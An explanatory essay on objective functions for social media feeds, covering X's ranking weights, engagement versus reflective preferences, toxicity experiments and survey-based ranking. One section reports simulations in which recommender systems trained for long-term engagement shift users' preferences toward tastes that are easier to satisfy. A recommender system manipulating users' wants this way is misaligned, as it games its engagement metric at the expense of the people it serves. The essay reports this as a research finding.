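# Objective Functions for Social Media Feeds Beyond Engagement

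## How a feed is ranked and what its objective function is

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees when they open an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X. The simplest kind is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms now rely instead on a recommender system, software that selects and orders items for a person from a larger pool. The pool can contain billions of posts, and the person will look at a few dozen, so how the system selects posts strongly affects what people read and whose posts reach an audience.

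That rule is built around an objective function, the quantity that engineers design a ranking system to maximise. On today's platforms it consists mostly of predicted engagement, which is measurable user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Many researchers and philosophers think engagement is a poor objective, and their proposed replacements include what users would want after informed thought, approval from people on opposite political sides, a just distribution of attention, and the quality of public deliberation. A platform that rejects engagement still needs some objective for ordering posts. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a synthesis by researchers from universities, platforms and broadcasters, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out that a rule against promoting false news gives no guidance on which true stories to put first.

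### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

Most commercial recommender systems follow a similar sequence of steps, and X (Twitter until 2023) offers the most detailed public example. Its parent company, xAI, published code for the main feed, called For You, in early 2026, but left out a good deal. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun, who called the release "redacted". *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added much of the missing material on 13 August 2026, including the numbers that set the order of posts.

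When a person opens the feed, the software first gathers candidates, which are posts that might appear. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code, names two main sources. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the person follows, and Phoenix searches the rest of the network for posts that suit the person's past behaviour. This search is deliberately fast and rough, because examining every post closely for every viewer would take too much computing power. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated reading of the code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts.

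Filters then thin the pool. X drops duplicates, posts the person has already seen, posts from accounts they have blocked or muted, and posts containing words they have muted. Moderation also removes posts that break the platform's rules. After ranking, X runs a further visibility check, which is stricter for posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a sensible reason for the difference. A spam detector that catches nearly all spam will also catch some innocent posts, and hiding an innocent post does more damage when the person follows its author.

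For each post that remains, a neural network predicts how the viewer will react. X's model makes about sixty predictions, including the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the link or a new follow, and the chance that the viewer will mute the author, report the post or tap "not interested". A few predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post. The model uses the viewer's recent activity and a longer-term profile it has learned, so the same post gets different predictions for different people.

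Separate software combines the predictions for each post into one number, the ranking score, and sorts the posts by that score. X selects fifty posts and shows thirty-five. The extra posts replace any that fail the last visibility check.

### The scoring formula

The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of behaviour 1 × predicted probability of behaviour 1) + (weight of behaviour 2 × predicted probability of behaviour 2) + … and so on through all the behaviours.

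The formula can be read as a points system in which each behaviour earns a post a fixed number of points, equal to its weight. A post's score is the number of points it would earn on average from this viewer. Showing the thirty-five posts with the highest scores gives the feed the largest expected total, and in that sense the score is the system's objective function. Real formulas often have further terms. Stray and colleagues mention the credibility of the source, for instance, which is not a prediction about the viewer.

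Antipov lists these weights from X's August release:

| Behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Click on an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
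| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Some weights depend on who is involved. A predicted reply to an original post has a weight of 20 instead of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other. Each expected second of viewing adds 0.004 to the score, so thirty seconds add 0.12, the same as a 24 per cent chance of a like.

The weights multiply the probability that the present viewer will report or like a post, not the number of reports and likes the post has already collected. Soon after the release, people began to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The figure of 468 holds only for a single viewer's predicted reactions, where a rise of 0.001 in the probability of a report offsets a rise of 0.468 in the probability of a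 like. But according to the developers, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a post has a 5 per cent chance of a like, that adds 0.025 to its score, and a report a thousand times less likely subtracts about 0.012.

The developers say the penalty is so large because a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the order at all. This makes the table hard to read as a list of what X values. X may have given a copied link a weight of 20 because it values such sharing highly, or only to compensate for how seldom people do it, and readers cannot tell which from the weight alone.

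*What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the relative weights from a file that Twitter published in 2023. A like counted half as much as a retweet, as it still did in August 2026. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 75 if the author answered it. By August 2026 an ordinary reply counted as much as five reposts. The comparison is approximate because the prediction models behind the two formulas differ, but it indicates how far a company can move its weights while keeping the same kind of formula. Platforms tend to adjust their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

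### How one weight can reverse the order

Suppose either of two posts could take the top place in one person's feed, and only three behaviours matter: a like, a share by copied link, and a tap on "not interested". The weights are X's from August, and the probabilities are invented. Post A, perhaps a friend's holiday photograph, has a 0.20 chance of a like, a 0.005 chance of a share and a 0.002 chance of "not interested". Post B, perhaps a clip from a political argument, has chances of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 for the same three behaviours.

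Post A: (0.5 × 0.20) + (20 × 0.005) − (43.2 × 0.002) = 0.100 + 0.100 − 0.086 = 0.114

Post B: (0.5 × 0.05) + (20 × 0.03) − (43.2 × 0.01) = 0.025 + 0.600 − 0.432 = 0.193

Post B ranks first because its better chance of a share outweighs its fewer likes and the greater annoyance it causes. In the next case, the penalty for "not interested" rises from 43.2 to 55.72, roughly the level that X reached in several steps during the autumn of 2026, and everything else stays the same.

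Post A: 0.100 + 0.100 − 0.111 = 0.089

Post B: 0.025 + 0.600 − 0.557 = 0.068

Post A now ranks first, although the posts, the viewer and the model's predictions are unchanged. Post B is five times as likely as Post A to draw a "not interested", so each extra point of penalty lowers Post B's score by 0.01 and Post A's by only 0.002. Post B's lead therefore shrinks by 0.008 per point and disappears when the penalty passes about 53.

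Changing the weight of a like moves the penalty at which the two posts switch places but does not eliminate the switch. If a like is weighted 0.708 instead of 0.5, Post B leads 0.203 to 0.155 under the lighter penalty and trails 0.078 to 0.130 under the heavier one. The switch then happens at a penalty of about 49.

X adjusts the scores after adding them up, so the weights alone do not decide the order. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from followed accounts. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, the third 43.75 per cent, and so on towards a floor of 25 per cent. Under the August weights, Post B would still lead by 0.145 to 0.114 if it came from an account the viewer did not follow. If it were also the second post by that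 account in the same feed, its score would fall to 0.090 and it would lose the lead.

Two further adjustments have little to do with how much the viewer is likely to engage. One can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place. The other spreads out similar posts, even if some lower-scoring posts then rank above higher-scoring ones. A weighted sum could not easily do this, because X's model scores each candidate without reference to the others, and variety, as Stray and colleagues note, is a property of a whole set of posts. For any aim that concerns the mix of posts in a feed rather than the merit of each one, engineers must either score entire lists, which is slower and takes more computing power, or correct the order afterwards.

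### Four things that people call the objective

Disputes about what a platform "optimises for" are often confused because the phrase can refer to the model's training target, the ranking score, the launch metric or the company's aim of profit. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

A model is trained to predict accurately how people will react to a post. It learns from records of what people did when shown a post, and training adjusts it until its predicted probabilities fit those records as closely as possible. This training does not determine which reactions are good, so a model that correctly gives a post a 1 per cent chance of being reported has met its target whether or not the company wants reports.

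That judgment enters with the ranking score. X keeps its weights in a configuration file separate from the model, so engineers could raise the penalty in the example without retraining the model. The model gives Posts A and B the same probabilities before and after that change. Engineers also commonly train a better model on more data and leave the weights untouched. Posts then change places because the predictions have improved, even though the company has not changed what it counts as a good reaction.

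A launch metric is a company-level measure, such as daily users or time spent, used to decide whether to keep a change to the feed. According to Stray and colleagues, engineers usually try the change on stored data and then run an A/B test, in which a small group of users receives the new version while others keep the old one. If some measures rise and others fall, teams negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. They may also set "guardrails", which limit how far later changes may reduce a measure the company wants to protect.

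Suppose X tests the heavier penalty this way and finds that users tap "not interested" 10% less often but also spend 0.5% less time in the app. If X judges changes by time spent, it will discard the new weight, but if it judges them by how many people still use the app six months later, it might keep the weight. Switching from the first measure to the second wouldn't immediately change the formula or retrain any model, but it would change which formulas X keeps from then on, which may matter more than any single weight.

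Profit is further removed from the ranking objective. Stray and colleagues caution that better selection of content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings. A subscription service needs people to renew, and current systems handle such long-term outcomes badly. On platforms funded by advertising, one system often picks the posts and another, with its own objective, picks the advertisements. A platform that moved from advertising to subscriptions could still use daily users as its launch metric and keep the same weights and model. Ranking by engagement does not require a profit motive either, since a publisher that runs its recommender for other reasons can still order its stories by predicted clicks.

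In practice, the levels affect one another. A new weight changes what people see and therefore what they do, and the next round of training uses records of that behavior. But the distinction between the levels matters to anyone who wants a different feed. If a reformer persuades engineers to change the ranking score, the change may still fail its A/B test because the launch metric is still time spent. And a critic who blames the prediction model is usually mistaken, because an equally accurate model could be used with very different weights.

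### Why engagement became the usual choice

Stray and colleagues define engagement as a set of behaviours that occur in the ordinary use of a platform and are thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. By this definition, engagement is always a proxy: designers choose a measurable behaviour because they believe it indicates something valued but hard to measure. Tapping "not interested" is also a behaviour, and X gives it a negative weight, so a formula made of behavioural predictions does not necessarily maximise activity.

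The most obvious advantage of behavioural data is quantity. Platforms have many orders of magnitude more of it than of their two other main sources of evidence about value, user surveys and the judgments of paid raters. The volume matters because the model has to estimate the chance of uncommon acts for each viewer and each post, which it can learn to do only from a very large number of examples.

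The data also cost little to collect, since people generate them by using the app. People soon tire of answering surveys, and raters must be paid and often disagree. A test can also detect a change in clicks or viewing time while it is still running, but a change in someone's well-being may take months or years to appear. Stray and colleagues list optimising for such long-term outcomes among the field's open problems.

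Advertising gives companies a commercial reason to prefer the same data. Advertisements appear between posts, so a person who scrolls further passes more of them, and the platform has more space to sell. Critics sometimes overstate this connection, since advertisements often have their own ranking system and an extra minute of scrolling is worth more in some places than in others. Still, a platform that depends on advertising has little reason to look for an objective that shortens visits.

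Engagement is often related to what people value. People tend to answer friends they care about, finish videos they enjoy and pass on articles they think someone else should read. Without a record of such behaviour, a recommender system would have little basis for estimating what a new post might be worth to a particular reader. But engagement can also rise while the value it is supposed to indicate stays flat or falls.

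Companies have already begun to supplement engagement with survey responses. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube has asked viewers how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Only a small fraction of users see such a question, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. They can then add the prediction to the ranking score with its own weight, as they do with predicted likes. The formula can therefore include objectives other than engagement, if someone can find a measure of them good enough to predict.

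## What engagement measures and where it departs from what people want

Engagement is worth maximising only if it tracks something people want, and "want" can mean at least three things. A person's revealed preference is what an observer infers they want from what they do. Their stated preference is what they say they want when asked, and their reflective preference is what they would want after informed thought. The three often agree. For example, someone who watches all of a video on mending a bicycle will probably say they wanted to watch it, and further thought is unlikely to change their mind.

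Engagement departs from what people want when, for example, someone scrolls for an hour in bed each night and wishes each morning that she had not. Her behaviour reveals a steady preference for the hour of scrolling, but her stated preference depends on what she is asked and when. At eleven at night she may truthfully tell the app that she wants more posts like the one on her screen, yet at seven the next morning she tells a friend that she doesn't want to spend that night the same way. Both answers can be sincere, because she may like nearly every post and still regret spending an hour on them.

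Anna's morning answer may not be her reflective preference, because guilt can distort a judgment just as tiredness can. After thinking it over, she might settle on twenty minutes, or she might decide that the hour is the only part of the day that belongs to her and that she has been too hard on herself. Nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so designers can only estimate it from what people do and say.

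### The argument for engagement

The case for ranking by engagement rests on three premises:

1. People act on what they want.
2. Engagement records how people act.
3. A feed should give people what they want.

If all three hold, it seems that a feed should show people the posts they will engage with most. Economists reason similarly when they infer what shoppers value from what they buy. The argument also has democratic appeal because it appears to let users, rather than engineers or officials, decide what a feed should show.

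The argument that optimizing for engagement gives people what they want works only if "want" means the same thing throughout. Someone who keeps scrolling at night wants to in the sense that she feels a pull and acts on it, and in that sense people nearly always act on what they want. But the claim that a feed should give people what they want is plausible mainly when "want" means what they would want on reflection. A defender of engagement therefore has to show that people usually feel pulled toward what they would want on reflection.

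### Do people act on what they want?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl out of reach. The bowl looks the same in both cases. If it had held salad, a refill would be a fairly safe guess.

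Their mathematical model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the post on the screen and, if the post appeals to it, moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but can decide to leave only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it still wants to be there.
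- W is what the time spent on one post would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this "moreishness", a word for food that is hard to stop eating.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user remains only as long as posts keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W. Altogether:

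session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app and both quantities are zero. Let v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the reflective self wants five posts on average. Suppose the platform then makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Average session, in posts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
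| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

If a team raised moreishness, p, from 0 to 0.9, session length would almost triple, but that measure would not show that user welfare had fallen by 90%. If the team raised p slightly further, users would quit "cold turkey" and usage would suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves users with zero welfare. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, but it treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so the problem would remain even without advertising.

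Longer sessions can also mean higher welfare. If p stays at zero and q rises until the reflective self wants nine posts instead of five, welfare rises from 10 to 18. A nine-post session can therefore have a welfare of 6 or 18, and we can't tell which from session length alone. Moreish posts may also be more valuable. If each 0.1 increase in p also adds 0.1 to the value of a post, welfare rises to a peak of about 11.5 when sessions last six posts. It then falls as sessions lengthen, and is again zero at nearly twenty posts.

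Engagement can be misleading even when people don't act on impulse. Suppose a feed offers someone with a dripping tap a long series of repair videos when one short clip would have been enough, and the viewer deliberately chooses to continue at each step. In the model, v might fall to 1.5 while q rises to 0.9. The session then doubles from five posts to ten, and welfare halves from 10 to 5.

People like Anna can really regret using an app and still keep it, contrary to the common reply that they would delete it. In the model, when p is 0.9, she gains 10 from the five posts she wanted and loses 9 on the nine that follow. Opening the app is still just worth it, though she is right to regret almost two-thirds of the session. Her return the next night is evidence that she prefers the whole session to none, but not that she wants it to last so long.

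Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, so their model cannot be used to decide whether Anna's morning judgment should take priority. They also assume that users roughly foresee what a visit will be worth, which leaves out people who open an app from habit and wish they had not. The model establishes only that engagement and welfare can diverge, and experiments are needed to find out how often they do on real platforms.

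### What a record of behaviour leaves out

Engagement data record what people did but not why. A simple count of replies treats congratulating a friend the same as insulting a stranger. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found signs that this limitation affects what people see on X. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about nineteen personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds.

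On X, posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but posts that the platform's software was more likely to promote tended to conflict with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers traced the mismatch to replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the pattern. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed with much of the explanation, saying that angry replies had been bringing people more of the same. He said X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts, which by his account cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

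In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested how toxic content affects engagement by hiding some of it. They recruited 742 people to install a desktop browser extension. After two weeks of passive recording, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for a randomly chosen group, without notice. A classifier estimated what share of human raters would find each post or comment rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. Over six weeks it hid 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity that people saw by 73 per cent.

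People in this group used the platforms less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 per cent, and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The effect on all the measures of engagement combined was small, at 0.054 standard deviations.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the revealed-preference inference that hiding the posts made these people worse off because they chose to spend less time on what was left. A user may dislike a toxic post and still be unable to resist the comments beneath it, in which case more toxicity brings more clicks and less enjoyment. In a survey experiment with 4,120 other people, they varied how many toxic posts each person saw. Those who saw more were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even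 though doing so took time and earned them nothing.

The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. They found some evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that people disliked reading it. They found no such difference for a profane post, which people found more entertaining than a milder version. Toxic posts seem to attract clicks through curiosity, whether or not people are glad to have read them. The evidence on welfare is thin, and the researchers left welfare out of the abstract when they revised the paper in May 2026.

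In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension with 664 people and found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Loneliness may be part of the explanation, since the people whose feeds had changed also felt lonelier. Given the results of the two experiments, we can't assume that either a fall or a rise in engagement means a gain in welfare.

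### What Twitter users said about their feeds

The most direct comparison of engagement with stated preference is a study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person judged both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results.

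The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. An earlier version of the paper reports that 62 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and that 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, against 38 per cent. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. The ranking raised readers' reported happiness as well as their anger, sadness and anxiety.

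Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform compared with a chronological feed. But when users said which tweets they wanted, the ranked feed scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed overall, and 0.18 lower for political tweets. The extra time was therefore a poor guide to what users said they wanted, especially for political tweets.

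The study has limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and judging twenty tweets one by one is unlike ordinary scrolling. The reactions may also have been short-lived. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on how much more warmly people felt towards their own side than towards the other. The question about each tweet also measured a preference stated on the spot, so a person like Anna could answer yes to all ten tweets and still wish she had put the phone down.

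### Should a feed give people what they want?

If behaviour is a poor record of what people want, a platform could ask them. Milli's team simulated such a feed using answers they already had from users. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then built a feed from the ten highest-scoring of roughly twenty available tweets.

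Tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, and were less partisan and hostile. Almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Users mostly wanted less hostility toward their own side, and attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Political opponents wrote 16 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed, compared with 11 per cent in the chronological feed.

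The trade-off may be milder on a real platform, which has far more than twenty posts to choose from. Half of the tweets in this pool came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers tested a variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, hostile content fell sharply, users' stated preferences were just as well satisfied, and exposure to their own side did not increase.

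The third premise would be open to doubt even if platforms knew exactly what people want, because some wants harm the person who has them or other people. Stray and colleagues raise the case of someone with an eating disorder who asks for dieting videos. If research indicates that such videos make the disorder worse, a platform may have good reason, or even a duty, not to show them. A feed that hides political opponents could satisfy all its users and still leave them ill-informed about one another.

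### When the feed changes the preferences

All three premises treat a person's wants as fixed before the feed responds to them. But someone who sees chess videos for a month may come to want them, and the platform will then record a taste it helped create.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines how recommender systems can change what users want. Some engineers now train these systems by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by finding posts that suit a user's tastes, but also by shifting the user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A taste may be easier to satisfy because more content exists for it, or because people who strongly hold it engage more. Standard engagement measures don't account for the change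 itself, so a system that completely replaced someone's interests would score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe the preferences of real ones. They gave each system three scores, for how well its recommendations fitted the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they had started with, and the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random posts. The researchers treat the random feed as a rough stand-in for natural change.

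| What the system maximised | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for unwanted shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training for long-term engagement gave the best score by current preferences, the only score that engagement reflects. The same recommendations had no value when judged by what users had wanted at the start. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. Training only for immediate engagement also shifted users' tastes, but less strongly, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

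The simulation shows that the danger is possible, but it falls well short of proving that any platform has pushed its users towards particular tastes. The researchers designed it so that users with certain tastes would behave more predictably, which created an advantage in pushing people towards those tastes. They also acknowledge that their measures are imperfect. A measure based on people's initial preferences, for example, would count it as harm when someone learns to enjoy jazz.

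Asking people what they want does not solve this problem, because a feed can change what they say as well as what they do. After two years of political quarrels, Anna might sincerely ask for more of them. Earlier rankings had influenced even the chronological feed used as a baseline in the Twitter study, because people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, and those rankings had affected which accounts they followed.

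### What can be said for engagement

Even good posts can't inform people or cheer them up if nobody reads them, so any objective for a feed needs some way to detect whether people are paying attention. Their behaviour is the obvious signal. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content strongly tempts people to keep consuming more and all of it has roughly equal value. An app for chess lessons might meet those conditions, but a feed that mixes family news, celebrity gossip and political fights probably does not.

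Stated preferences are also flawed. Some are aspirational, so a user who asks for long reports on climate policy may sincerely hope to read them, but a feed full of them would be useless to him if he skips every one. Others are insincere because people like to give answers that sound respectable, which researchers call social desirability bias.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by asking twenty Americans aged 18 to 24 to build a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants built feeds with more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed had, and found them more satisfying. However, the researchers had deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, and people may be more high-minded when they choose for someone else. The study gives little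 evidence of how much the participants would have liked using such a feed themselves.

Defenders of engagement can also object that it is presumptuous to overrule what people do based on what they would want on reflection. If a platform discounts a user's scrolling, an employee has to guess what that user would prefer, and the guess may be wrong or self-serving. This is a good reason to distrust designers who claim to know what their users want, but it is a weaker defence of ranking by engagement, because engineers already decide which actions to count and how much weight to give each one.

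A platform doesn't necessarily lose engagement by ranking for something other than engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

Milli's team suggest keeping engagement data and using survey answers to work out what different kinds of engagement mean. A platform might find, for example, that saving a recipe is good evidence that the user wanted it, but that continuing to scroll after forty minutes at midnight is weak evidence of what they want.

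## The user's own good as the objective

A platform could rank its feed by what is good for its users instead of by engagement. Designers who propose this may mean any of four objectives.

| Objective | What the platform tries to increase | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with single posts | How highly people rate a post they have just seen | Survey answers about that post |
| Long-term retention | The chance that people still use the platform months later | Return visits |
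| Reflective endorsement | How well the feed fits what people would want after informed thought | Considered choices and stated aims |
| Well-being | How well people's lives go | Surveys about mood, health or satisfaction with life |

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Hedonists think it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants, and many count only the wants that would survive informed thought. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Reflective endorsement fits desire theory closely, while "well-being" could mean any of the three. On all three views, retention matters only as evidence of something else.

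In *Recommended Selves* (2025), the philosopher Etienne Brown contrasts two people whose happiness is hard to compare. Rosa is often in a bad mood but finds purpose in her work with autistic children. Jamal, an investment banker, is cheerful except when he thinks about spending his life making the rich richer, and a few games of pickleball soon take his mind off it. A hedonist would probably judge Jamal better off, but someone whose list of goods includes meaningful work might favour Rosa.

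Suppose a platform can fill Jamal's feed with pickleball clips, market rumours, or essays by people who left banking to teach. He gives the clips five stars. He gives the rumours two, but opens the app twenty times a day to check them in case he misses something. The essays spoil his evening, yet on reflection he would want to read them because he has spent too long avoiding the question of whether to do the same. A feed ranked for satisfaction would show him the clips, one ranked for retention would show him the rumours, and one ranked for reflective endorsement would show him the essays. To rank for his well-being, the platform would first have to decide what well-being is. A hedonist might choose the clips, while an objective-list theorist might prefer that Jamal close the app and have dinner with his friends.

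### Asking about single posts

Platforms rank for satisfaction by predicting how each user would answer a survey question about a post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop at which five of seven platforms said they already used such surveys. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, which has an advantage over counting likes because a small share of users often produces most of the likes, and people can organise to inflate them.

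The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. They can still improve a feed, because the platform chooses a few posts from thousands. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, the actual answers for the 1 per cent of posts with the highest predictions will average about half a standard deviation above the mean.

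A more serious problem is that few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be representative even when the invitations are random. If hurried or irritated users dismiss the question, the model is trained mostly on patient users' answers and applies their tastes to everyone. Several platforms also found that how well the same model worked varied between kinds of content, such as cats and politics, so they may need to collect extra answers where it does badly.

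The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. People answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?", and "worth your time" is so easy a standard to meet that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube has tried to spread out the answers with a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose its question to get the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

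Using predicted survey answers in ranking can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent.

### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube's recommendations first relied heavily on clicks. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on several videos and finds only fans talking about the match. Each click counts as a success, although the viewer has not found what they wanted. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company later reported that retention had risen in the long run.

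Watch time was also flawed, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It checks its predicted ratings against real answers kept out of the training data. This measure still favours longer videos, because a forty-minute video with four stars adds forty times as much valued watchtime as a one-minute video with five.

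The company's stated aims have since become broader and harder to check. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was adopting a measure called "quality watch time" before deciding how it would work. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, said the objective was long-term user value, judged by whether people return and feel the platform delivered value. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that he gave no supporting data. Beaupré also said the importance of each signal varies between people and even for one person over time, so outsiders have no fixed formula to examine. In June 2026 YouTube had replaced the dislike button on its short videos with a heart, which removed one of the clearest ways for viewers to show dissatisfaction.

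### Inferring value from a rare signal

Surveys interrupt people, but a button they press unprompted can provide similar evidence. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one to rethink Twitter's notifications, which recommend tweets. They assumed that a user either values a notification or does not, and that this cannot be observed directly. They wanted to calculate the probability that the user values it from everything the user did, and for this they needed one behaviour, the anchor, whose meaning they could assume. They chose pressing the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

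A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an anchor works. Suppose users press "See less often" on 0.2 per cent of all notifications, and that they value half of them and never press the button on those. They then press it on 0.4 per cent of the notifications they don't value. Now suppose they press it on only 0.04 per cent of the notifications they retweet. If pressing depends only on value, the share of retweeted notifications they don't value is 0.04 ÷ 0.4, or 10 per cent, so a retweet indicates value with a probability of 0.9.

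The same calculation fails for clicks, because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before deciding that they want fewer like it. If they press the button on 0.5 per cent of clicked notifications, the unvalued share comes out at an impossible 125 per cent. Milli and colleagues met this problem in three days of Twitter data. When they assumed that behaviours were connected only through value, most of the estimated probabilities were negative. They then modelled which actions lead to which others, and found it especially important to include the fact that clicking on or opening a notification makes people more likely to press the button later.

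| Behaviour | Probability of value without that link | With that link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The finished model can account for combinations of behaviours, which a simple weighted sum can't. For example, a long session was strong evidence of value when the user had entered the app by opening the notification (0.906), but much weaker evidence when the user was already in the app and clicked (0.641).

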